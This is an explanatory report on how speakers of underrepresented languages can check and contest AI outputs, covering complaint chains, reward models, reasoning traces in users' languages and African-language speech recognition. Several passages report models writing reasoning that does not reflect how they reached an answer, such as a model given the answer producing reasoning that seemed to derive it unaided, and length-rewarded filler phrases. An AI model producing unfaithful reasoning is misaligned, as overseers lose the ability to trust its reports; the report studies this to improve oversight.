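# Can speakers of underrepresented languages oversee and correct AI systems?

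## What it takes to oversee an AI system, and who is underrepresented

Human oversight of AI means that people can notice what an AI system does, object to it and get it changed. They check outputs, report errors, appeal decisions and rate answers, and some red-team the system, deliberately probing it for harmful or faulty behaviour. Nearly all of these oversight channels depend on language, because a person has to understand what the system produced and then explain an objection clearly to somebody else. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train, test and staff their systems mainly in a few of them, especially English. A channel that works well in English may therefore work badly, or not at all, in Hausa or Nepali.

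### Five steps from a wrong answer to a correction

In a hypothetical case, a tailor in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a tax office's chatbot in Hausa whether she owes a levy on her shop. The chatbot says she does and names a sum, but the rules exempt shops as small as hers. She suspects a mistake and types a complaint into the chat window. Five things must then happen for the error to be corrected.

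1. She understands the output: what the chatbot told her, and whether it was a final decision or only advice.
2. She recognises the error. This is harder than it sounds, because a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares AI with a tractor built for huge farms. Anyone can see that the tractor does not suit a one-acre plot, whereas an ill-fitting AI model still produces confident, expert-looking text.
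3. She expresses the objection, in speech or writing, in her own words. Those may include some English, since many people mix languages within a sentence (linguists call this code-switching).
4. Someone or something understands it. That could be a clerk, a translation program, or software that sorts complaints before any person sees them.
5. Someone with the authority to act on it does so, and she learns the result.

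Losses compound across the steps. For illustration, if the five steps are independent and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A gap of 25 percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 60 points at the end. Making one step perfect while the other four stay at 70% raises the chain's success rate to only 24%.

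In practice, the steps are probably not independent. Someone who reads the reply easily is also more likely to write a clear complaint, and if the same 70% of people passed every step, the chain would succeed 70% of the time. A tester can avoid assuming independence by following the same cases through every step and measuring each step's pass rate only among the cases that passed the previous one. Multiplying those rates gives the overall success rate, however the steps depend on each other. Testing each step on a new group of volunteers is cheaper, but multiplying the resulting rates assumes independence again.

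Official descriptions of oversight often ask for less than these five steps. The World Bank defines "human-in-the-loop" systems as those that cannot complete an action without human input or approval, and "human-on-the-loop" systems as those that run by themselves while a person monitors them and can intervene. A tax officer who reads no Hausa could satisfy either definition. Oversight will count as meaningful here only if it meets four conditions, each judged against what speakers of the best-served language get from the same system:

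- Access: people can reach the channel at comparable cost and effort.
- Comprehension: they can understand the output and what they are entitled to contest.
- Competent review: whoever handles the objection, person or machine, knows the language and the subject well enough to judge it.
- Effect: valid objections change outcomes about as often, and about as fast.

The comparison also needs a minimum success rate, because oversight can fail equally in every language. For example, a complaints form that nobody reads is useless to speakers of any language. A test should therefore report the success rate for each language as well as the gap between languages.

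Access to AI systems depends partly on the price of getting online. In poorer countries, a five-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who pays that much for data may not spend it on disputing a chatbot's answers.

### Correcting one decision and changing the model

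If the tax office cancels the tailor's levy, it has corrected one decision, but the chatbot may still give the next shopkeeper the same wrong answer. A developer may also fix the fault in a later version while the tailor's bill stands. An appeals process can therefore have an excellent record of correcting decisions without improving the AI system.

Many public chatbots look up local documents and compose their answers from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Buenos Aires added it to a city chatbot that guides residents through more than 1,300 government procedures, according to the World Bank. If an answer is wrong because a document is outdated, an official can replace the document and correct the answer for everyone without changing the model. But a better document won't help if the model misreads Hausa. That complaint has to reach people who can retrain or replace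 the model.

Those people use human feedback in a particular form. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing. Annotators, the people who label or rank model outputs, then read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Each such record is a preference comparison. From many thousands of them, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method, the difference between two scores stands for the probability that an annotator would prefer the first answer:

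P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that an annotator is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers also increasingly use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person. It can supply the comparisons or mark the tests used to decide whether a new version is good enough to release.

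The tailor's complaint will influence training only if someone turns it into an example that a developer can use, because it is not a preference comparison. A reward model will score Hausa answers even if no annotator ever compared two of them, by extrapolating from other languages. The extrapolation may be good, but nobody can tell from the score alone, so somebody who knows Hausa has to check.

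Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere expect automated judges to be less reliable in languages with little data (*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, 2025). They describe a vicious cycle in which developers now train models partly on text written by other models, which favours languages that already have good models, while weak judges make progress in the remaining languages hard to measure. The examples that teach models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English. Safety training also rarely takes place in other languages, according to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

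Finding speakers to do the work is also difficult. Cohere's Aya project recruited volunteers around the world to write and check training examples. Peppin and colleagues report that its Burmese group began with 35 motivated people, whose contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

### Which languages are underrepresented

A low-resource language has little digitised text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. (Labelled data are examples to which a person has added the right answer, such as a translation.) The usual scale has six classes, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) gives the number of languages in each:

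| Class | Digital resources | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very low presence, no unlabelled data | 2,191 | Bora |
| 1 | Low presence, some unlabelled data | 222 | Navajo |
| 2 | Low presence, some labelled data | 19 | Zulu |
| 3 | Moderate presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Hebrew |
| 4 | Much unlabelled data, less labelled | 18 | Hungarian |
| 5 | Dominant, with heavy investment | 7 | Spanish |

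About 97% of these languages fall into the bottom two classes. The classes are coarse, though, and a language's standing can vary by subject. *Structural Silence* (2026) notes that Bengali is in the middle, with some research on translation and sentiment analysis but much less on using Bengali for programming or teaching. *BYOL* (2026) classifies languages by word count instead. It calls a language extremely low-resource if a large cleaned collection of web text contains no more than 5 million words of it, and low-resource if it contains up to 2 billion.

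None of these scales accounts for how many people speak a language. An underrepresented language is one with far less presence in AI training data, testing and staffing than its number of speakers would suggest. A language with 500 speakers may have almost no data and still not be underrepresented, because it has no less than its size would predict. Arabic has plenty of text and dedicated attention from the big developers, but little text for its number of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists speaker numbers beside each language's estimated share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly use for training. Arabic has 370 million speakers and 0.65% of the archive, while Polish has 40 million speakers and 2.04%. Finnish has 5.5 million speakers and 0.37%, about forty times as much text per speaker as Nepali, which has 32 million speakers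 and 0.053%.

According to the World Bank, English accounted for 42.6% of the web addresses in Common Crawl in February 2026, and accounts for 61.1% of the training datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and data. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

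*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough count of AI resources by language, based on a search covering 6,003 languages. Among languages with at least one model on Hugging Face, speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models. The reported slope implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and ten models. A model on Hugging Face shows, as the researchers stress, that somebody made an effort for a language, but not that the model is any good.

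Anyone trying to supply missing language data needs to know why it is missing. In the Stanford HAI interview *Closing the Digital Divide in AI*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes three groups of languages: those with few speakers, those whose speakers have put little text into digital form, and those with both speakers and data but no money or staff to work on them. Existing text may also represent a language and its culture poorly, according to Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025). The same paper notes that large US firms build most of the models that cover a hundred languages or more, while universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South build regional models for ten to twenty. A speaker who wants a model changed may well find the regional builder easier to reach.

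Counting by language also hides differences within each language. Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, differs from what people speak in Cairo or Casablanca. The World Bank cites an experiment that replaced one key term in formal Arabic sentences with its everyday equivalent. When the replacement was Egyptian, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. A system that does well on a test in formal Arabic can therefore make many more errors when people write to it the way they talk.

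Tests tend to favour standard varieties. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, because otherwise their linguists could not agree on which sentences were correct. This rule is sensible for a grammar test, but it excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts.

Accent is a separate matter and affects only speech. Speech recognition can handle a speaker's accent badly even in English, the best-resourced language. Engineers measure transcription errors by word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Recordings are even scarcer than text. The World Bank reports that most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio.

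### How well current models handle these languages

Results in this area go out of date quickly. The World Bank cites a finding that models score an average of 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French, but the benchmark behind it first appeared in 2024, and newer figures look very different. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers using its Claude models, reports scores on a translated test of general knowledge as a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba and 99.2% in Swahili. In October 2025, Anthropic's highest listed figure for Yoruba was 78.9%. Anthropic used a different set of translated questions then, so the two Yoruba figures are not strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

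On this kind of test, the best model has nearly closed the gap for Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same table, scores 87.0%. A tax office that pays for every query might well choose a smaller model, and the tailor would then have to deal with that one. The table also covers only 15 languages, and a test of general knowledge doesn't show whether a model can follow an angry complaint in colloquial Yoruba.

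Tests of the language itself are less encouraging. Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS evaluated more than 50 models in 30 languages. They had models translate English sentences into each language and back, then compared the result with the original. Quality closely followed a language's share of the web (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share), although the gap for low-resource languages has narrowed with successive models. They also asked models to judge whether sentences by professional linguists were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The linguists had picked sentences that current models found hard, so the score exaggerates the models' weakness in everyday text. Models erred more often by accepting bad sentences than by rejecting good ones, so a developer who uses such a model to check a chatbot's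 Hausa should expect it to miss faults that a speaker would catch.

Small open models, which anyone can download and run, do even worse in the least-resourced languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested Google's open Gemma 3 models in several sizes, the largest with 27 times as many parameters as the smallest. In low- and zero-resource languages, their accuracy stayed close to chance, even when the researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to the text instead of relying on their answers.

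## Checking whether speakers can read what the system did

The tailor in Kano can dispute her levy only if she can tell what the chatbot concluded and why. For a simple question, an answer in clear Hausa may be enough if it names the rule, because she can then compare the rule with her shop. In harder tasks, the mistake is harder to see. Suppose she types in her rent and takings and the chatbot works out her tax for the year. If it took her monthly takings for weekly ones, the final figure will be far too high, but the figure alone won't show why. She can find the mistake in the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write before their answer, but only if she can read it. A trace in any language may not reflect the computation behind the answer. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026), a model given the correct answer in advance wrote reasoning that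 seemed to reach that answer unaided.

### Why models reason in English

Developers usually teach a model to reason in two stages. They first fine-tune it on worked examples, which are far more plentiful in English than in any other language. Then they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at many problems. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets no reward for reasoning in the user's language, and there is some pressure to reason in English instead. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally got more answers right when they reasoned in English than in the language of the question. The advantage was larger for questions in low-resource languages, and larger on graduate-level science than on school maths.

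Rewarding the other language does not always work either. Jinnai, of the Japanese company CyberAgent, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model extra reward for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese. A version of the same model that had first been trained on a large amount of Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so it may have little to strengthen when a language has little text.

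### What Qi and colleagues measured

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the basic experiment on reading a model's reasoning in one's own language. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, four from the DeepSeek-R1 distilled series and two from Skywork-OR1. Each model answered 370 questions in each of 11 languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The questions came from competition maths, graduate-level science and primary-school maths.

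The researchers first simply asked each model to think in a given language. They then forced the matter by starting the trace themselves with a sentence in that language, roughly "By request, I will start thinking in Thai", and letting the model continue. The two largest models gave these results, averaged over the 11 languages:

| Model and test | Trace in the requested language: asked → forced | Correct answers: asked → forced |
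|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 32B, competition maths | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1 distilled 32B, graduate science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1 distilled 32B, primary-school maths | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork 32B, competition maths | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork 32B, graduate science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork 32B, primary-school maths | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

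Forcing the language of the trace lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 cases across six models and three tests. The loss was small on easy questions and large on hard ones, where a reader most needs the trace.

The averages don't show how erratically compliance varied between languages. On competition maths, the larger R1 model thought in Telugu as requested for 97% of Telugu questions, but in French for only 3% of French ones. When asked in Japanese to think in Japanese, it mostly wrote Chinese. French has far more text than Telugu, so a developer can't predict whether a model will comply from how much text a language has, and has to measure each language.

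Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 100 maths problems with worked solutions, machine-translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. On competition maths, the share of traces in the requested language rose from 29% to almost 100% for Thai, while accuracy fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. For Telugu, the share rose from 16% to almost 100% and accuracy fell from 24.3% to 0.2%. For Japanese, the share rose from 42% to 76% and accuracy fell from 14.6% to 4.9%. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy. On the science test, the Telugu model scored 3%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Accuracy again held up better on easy questions. On primary-school maths in Thai, the Thai model scored 50% before training, 47% after training on 100 examples and 54% after training on 250.

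### Whether better training removes the cost

Newer work has much reduced the loss, at least where data are plentiful. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) translated more than 2.5 million English reasoning examples into each of German, French, Italian and Spanish, and used them to train two small models that had reasoned only in English. Fine-tuning alone moved most of the reasoning into the target language but lowered maths and science scores by 4 to 34 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both correctness and use of the target language then brought every trace into that language. Both models ended at or above their original scores in German and Italian, but did less well in Spanish and French, where the larger model finished 12 and 9 points below its original average, respectively. The paper describes the Spanish and French models as recovering most of the points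 lost in fine-tuning, but by its own averages that is true of only one of the four.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did the same for Greek, starting from models by Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. None of the traces that the original Alibaba and OpenAI models wrote for 5,156 Greek questions were mainly in Greek. After fine-tuning, 97% to 98% were. The Alibaba model's maths score dropped from 92.9% to 83.3%, but much of the drop came from the fine-tuned model often leaving out the final line that the scoring program looked for. Among answers that included the line, the score was 96.0% before fine-tuning and 95.8% after.

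The two researchers also trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A difference of two or three points may therefore be noise when each model is trained only once, as in most studies of reasoning language.

Getting a model to reason well in Japanese was harder. Jinnai's final model wrote every trace in Japanese, even for English questions, and performed about as well as English-reasoning models on most English tests. It did worse than them on maths and science questions asked in Japanese, which is the case that matters to a Japanese user. Reasoning in Japanese didn't help with Japanese culture either. The model scored 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9% for the model it was built from. Jinnai thinks the heavy training on maths and code may be the cause, and concludes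 that capability alone doesn't yet justify switching to Japanese reasoning.

A lay reader can often judge a moral argument without technical knowledge, which makes moral questions a useful contrast. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adapted dilemmas to six languages (English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish) and had native speakers revise them. Forcing a 4-billion-parameter model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. The researchers then trained the model on its own successful reasoning in each language. The share of reasoning in the user's language rose by 62 points, and the score ended 2.02 points above the original model's. Hindi was an exception, because the original model scored highest there when no reasoning language was imposed. The method also gave the model a list of moral theories to apply, so the gain can't be credited to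 language alone.

These results suggest that models lose accuracy when producing a readable trace mostly because of how developers train them. But the successes are in languages with a great deal of text, or with existing national models and datasets, as in Greek. The results here include nothing comparable for Hausa or Yoruba. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, but it forced models to reason in a given language without training them to do so. On general-knowledge questions in Yoruba, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 42% to 20%. A 70-billion-parameter R1 model fell only from 40% to 36%, so scale helps, though neither model was accurate enough to rely on for a tax decision.

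### Whether the trace is any good once it is readable

A trace in the right language can still be a poor guide to what the system did. Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one character of the Japanese script hiragana, although the sample traces were fully Japanese. About 85% of the traces opened with some version of "Am I permitted to solve this problem?", probably because training rewarded traces above a minimum length. A reader might reasonably mistake this meaningless phrase for a sign of caution. Traces can also be too long. In one of the Greek tests, Alibaba's original model wrote a median of 1,010 words per trace for questions with short answers, and few people would read that much to check one answer.

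Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested whether reasoning traces support their own conclusions. They collected about 65,000 traces from six models in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean, translated the non-English ones into English, and removed the final answers. An automated judge then chose the answer that the remaining reasoning supported. For one Qwen model, the judge's choice did not match the model's answer in 2.2% of English cases and 9.8% of Korean ones. Another had a mismatch rate of 13.3% in Korean while getting 77% of the questions right. Translation may explain some of the gap, since the English traces did not need it.

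Mismatches between the reasoning and the answer were more common when the answer was wrong, up to 28% in Korean, so they give readers a slightly useful warning sign. But at least 72% of wrong answers came with reasoning that supported them. Readers who check only whether the reasoning supports the answer will miss most errors, so they also have to check the facts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the quality of reasoning traces by swapping them between languages. A 14-billion-parameter R1 model answered 87% of maths questions in Telugu correctly when given its own Chinese traces, but 40% of the same questions in Chinese when given its Telugu traces. So the Telugu traces contained worse reasoning, which means the model reasons less well for the Telugu speakers who oversee it than for Chinese speakers.

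They also changed a number in the last sentence of the trace to see whether the final answer would change to match. With a 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the answer repeated the altered number in 12% of English cases, 60% of Swahili cases and 61% of Thai cases. This could make the Swahili trace more useful to a reader, because an error in it is more likely to be what made the answer wrong. It could equally mean that the model is better at recovering from errors in English. Qwen3 models hardly ever repeated the altered number in any language, possibly because the test questions were in their training data.

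### Three options for a developer

The simplest option is to show the English trace, which doesn't reduce accuracy and is the text the model actually wrote. But this excludes everyone who doesn't read English well, and in the tailor's case that may include the only person who knows what her takings were. Telling users to switch to English themselves can get them worse responses if they aren't fluent. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on more than 190,000 variants of English writing requests and found that the least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent.

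Training the model to reason in the user's language lets the user read the original trace without translation. However, the model may be less accurate on hard questions, and the developer needs data and staff for every language. Running costs may rise or fall. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many per word as English. The Greek version of Alibaba's model still used only a third as many tokens as the original, because its traces were much shorter, while the Greek version of OpenAI's used 1.6 times as many. Engineers who read only English also can no longer audit the trace directly. Asking the model to reason in English may not help, since the first Greek models followed an explicit instruction to do so less than half the time.

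The third option is to let the model reason in English and then translate the trace. The case for this is fairly strong because the model keeps its full accuracy, engineers keep the English original, and one translation system can serve many models. There is also some evidence that translation preserves the content. When Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English and gave them back to the model, it usually did better with the translations than with the originals.

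Translating the trace for the user has three problems. The first is that it doesn't undo mistakes the model made earlier, when it translated the question into English. Saji and colleagues used an automated judge to estimate how often such mistakes caused wrong answers when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned in English. On primary-school maths, they accounted for 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On graduate science, the shares were 44% and 33%. A translated trace could still expose such a mistake if it restates the question and the user notices that it isn't what she asked. That works only if the second translation doesn't repeat the confusion of the first.

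Translators may also tidy up a reasoning trace. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one returned a neat summary, leaving out the false starts and corrections that show where the reasoning was shaky. They gave up on translation and had models solve each problem from scratch in Greek. Gurgurov and colleagues were more satisfied with machine-translated traces, but they worked with four well-resourced European languages and no human checked the translations.

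The last problem is that translation is worst where people need it most. Burkert and colleagues found that its quality closely follows a language's share of the web. A translated trace is probably the best choice at present for Greek or Korean. It might also be the best choice for Hausa, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing it on people who read Hausa.

### Testing readers with planted errors

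No published study appears to have tested whether speakers of underrepresented languages catch more errors when they can read the trace. Qi and colleagues assumed that a trace in the user's language helps, and wrote that a study with users was still essential. Ovalle and colleagues came nearest, with 72 human annotations of traces, but their annotators read English translations. A developer or regulator who wants to know will have to run the test, which need not be large:

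1. Collect about 40 real tasks from the service, and have a bilingual subject expert confirm a correct answer and trace for each.
2. Plant one error in half of them: a misread question, a false fact, a skipped condition or a slip in arithmetic. Carry the error through to the final answer. Otherwise readers need only notice that the trace and the answer disagree.
3. If the trace is a translation, plant the error in the English before translating, then have a bilingual checker confirm that it survived. A translator may silently correct it.
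4. Recruit people who resemble the service's users, and record how well they read English. Volunteers found online may read it much better than the tailor does.
5. Show each person some tasks with the output alone and others with output plus trace, assigned at random, and never the same task twice.
6. Ask whether the answer is right and, if not, what is wrong with it, in the reader's own words. Record the time taken.
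7. Run the same tasks in English with English speakers.

The score should be the share of faulty answers that readers flag minus the share of correct answers they flag, because someone who objects to everything will catch every error. Suppose Hausa readers flag 50% of faulty answers and 20% of correct ones from the output alone, a score of 30 points. With the trace, they flag 70% and 20%, a score of 50, so the trace adds 20 points. If it adds 35 points for English readers, the trace is helping Hausa readers, but less than it should.

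A study needs roughly 95 judgements of faulty answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors flagged. It needs more if each person makes several judgements, because those judgements are not independent. Twenty readers who each judge ten faulty answers, five in each condition, would be just enough for a first look.

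The explanations matter as much as the scores, because a reader who rejects a faulty answer for the wrong reason has not found the error, and her complaint would lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place. The test may also show that traces do harm, since a reader can be persuaded by a long, fluent argument to accept a wrong answer that she would have doubted on its own. If scores fall when the trace appears, the developer should shorten it or leave it out.

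## Checking whether spoken complaints and instructions are understood

The tailor in Kano may prefer to phone in her complaint, perhaps because she reads little or her keyboard lacks the hooked letters of written Hausa. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the languages without speech recognition are mainly oral and have few standard spellings. For their speakers, a voice line may be the only way to oversee an AI system, and it works only if the software transcribes them correctly. Mistakes are easy to miss because callers rarely see the transcript and the clerk who reads it rarely hears the call.

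### What word error rate counts

To work out the word error rate, a tester compares the software's transcript with a reference, a person's exact record of what the speaker said:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference

The rate can exceed 100%, because software can insert any number of words that nobody said.

Suppose a caller says, "The officer did not give me a receipt for payment." If the software drops "not", it gets one word in ten wrong, an error rate of 10%, and the office reads that she got a receipt. If it drops "the" and "a" instead, the error rate is 20%, but the complaint still means the same thing.

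Even a low word error rate leaves mistakes in many sentences. If errors are independent, the chance that a 12-word sentence has no errors is about 54% at a 5% error rate (0.95¹²) and under 0.1% at a 45% error rate (0.55¹²). Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when a lorry drives past, so the actual share of sentences without errors is somewhat higher.

Word error rate also leaves out callers whose language a system doesn't attempt to transcribe. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole speakers as examples of people who may have this problem. Their calls produce no transcript to score, so a tester has to count them separately as failures.

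### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Four recent benchmarks cover African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on unscripted speech. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on podcasts and videos in which people switch between languages, mostly into English. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) ran 52 openly available models on about 199,000 existing recordings. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on a one-hour studio recording of one man reading Mali's constitution in Bambara, a major language of the country.

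| Benchmark | Languages scored | Lowest word error rate | Builder of that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVox-v2, Awobade and colleagues | 14 | 23.8% (average) | Intron Health, the authors' employer |
| AfriSwitch, Ashungafac and colleagues | 12 | 35.9% (average) | Intron Health, the authors' employer |
| PazaBench, Muchai and colleagues | 39 | 32% (median) | Meta; the authors work at Microsoft |
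| Bambara, Diallo and colleagues | 1 | 46.8% | RobotsMali, where two of the authors work |

The Bambara leaderboard ranks systems by a combined score for words and characters. The system with the best score has a word error rate of 47.5% and comes from Djelia, where two other authors work.

In three of the four benchmarks, then, the authors' own organisations built the best system. Awobade and colleagues disclose this and say that they ran every system under identical conditions. But to clean two of their three collections of recordings, they listened to clips on which their "best-performing model" made unusually many errors and removed those with bad audio or wrong transcripts. They did not do the same for clips on which only the other systems made many errors. If the model was Intron's own Sahara, as seems likely, the cleaning favoured it. They kept about 90% of the clips, so the cleaning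 probably explains only part of Sahara's eight-point lead.

AfriSwitch gives some evidence against simple favouritism, since Intron's previous version of Sahara had the worst average of the five systems, at 59.9%. The new version's lead over Meta's system, which came second with 51.5%, is also large. However, the benchmark's table shows the new version winning nine of the 12 languages, while the text gives ten. Only Intron tested Sahara in these benchmarks. Meta's models appear in all four, and Meta ran none of them, so the evidence about Meta's models is more trustworthy.

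The tailor can expect software to get at least a quarter of her words wrong. On unscripted Hausa in AfriVox-v2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest word error rate at 26.9%, just ahead of Sahara at 28.5%. The largest Meta model in that test got 25.0% of words wrong in an older set of mainly scripted recordings and 50.2% in the unscripted ones. An office that chose it based on the older figure would get about twice as many errors as it expected on unscripted speech. When Hausa speakers mixed in English, the lowest error rate was 31.8%.

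The choice of system often matters more than the language. In AfriSwitch, the best system for Luganda had a word error rate of 43.9% and the worst had 96.0%. The gap also exceeded 40 points for Yoruba and Akan. Ashungafac and colleagues told every system the main language of each clip in advance, so a phone line that has to identify the language itself may do worse.

In one Swahili clip from their transcripts, a builder repeatedly uses the English phrase "plaster work". Meta's system left it out every time and produced fluent Swahili about work that was 90% complete, without saying what the work was. This added little to the word error rate because the missing words were a small share of the 33-word clip. In a complaint, the missing English word might well be "receipt" or "refund".

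Names and amounts are just as important, but current benchmarks provide little information about how well systems recognize them. Awobade and colleagues report that Sahara had error rates of 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on sentences containing names, compared with 16.1% on general speech. These rates count every error in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong. Gemini and Meta's largest model had slightly lower error rates on sentences containing numbers than on general speech.

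PazaBench covers the most systems, but it doesn't test noise or compare groups of speakers, and Muchai and colleagues warn that some models may have trained on the same public recordings. Their own Paza models had a median word error rate of 96%. In their tests, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model with a language-model decoder got 34% of words wrong and transcribed 7.5 seconds of audio per second. A simpler version got 39% wrong but was 17 times as fast. An office with many simultaneous callers might reasonably choose the faster version despite its extra errors.

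### Spelling and tone

A Bambara reader would probably find the transcripts better than their scores suggest. Bambara forms long compounds, and splitting the word for "judicial power" in two counts as two word errors even when every letter is correct. In one short sentence, such differences produced a word error rate of 85.7%, while the character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters, was only 5.9%. Bambara writers also use several spellings for the same word, but the scoring accepted only one.

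In tonal languages, pitch distinguishes one word from another. Without its tone marks, the Yoruba *igba* could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg". Testers often strip the marks before scoring, which gives the software credit for words it hasn't identified. Ashungafac and colleagues kept the marks, which may be one reason why the previous version of Sahara scored 27% on Yoruba in AfriVox-v2 and 90% in AfriSwitch, though the mixing with English must also have played a part. Keeping the marks can overstate the harm, because a Yoruba clerk can often work out the missing tone from context.

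Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, measured these errors separately. They described each sound by features such as nasality and tongue position, so that confusing two similar sounds counts as only a fraction of an error, and they scored tone by itself. They tested Yoruba and Uneme, an endangered language of Edo State in Nigeria. Their best model made these errors:

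| What the score counts | Yoruba | Uneme |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 78.8% | 99.7% |
| Characters | 30.5% | 46.1% |
| Features of sounds | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| Tones | 37.2% | 40.2% |

The Uneme model gets nearly every word wrong but most features of most sounds right, so it has learned more than its word errors suggest. A developer can use this information, which also shows that tone needs the most work. It doesn't help a caller much, because a clerk can't act on a transcript with so many wrong words. These were small research models that got 51% of English words wrong, so the figures don't show what the best systems can do in Yoruba.

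Chen and colleagues also had another speaker repeat some of the Uneme sentences slowly and deliberately. The word error rate rose from 99.7% to 162%, and the character error rate from 46% to 84%. The model had trained only on natural speech, and the new voice may account for part of the difference. Still, an office should test whether the recorded message "please speak slowly and clearly" helps before using it.

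### Accents within English

A speech recognition system can support a language and still work poorly for many of its speakers. Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Stanford News (2020) reported that the five systems made twice as many errors with African American speakers as with white speakers.

Companies have since replaced those systems, but accuracy still differs between groups. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems on speakers from four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Error rates varied with how people pronounced their vowels, most strongly for African American speakers. The paper concludes that pronunciation remains a main source of bias, more than vocabulary or grammar. If so, developers need more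 recordings of these speakers, and extra text won't help much.

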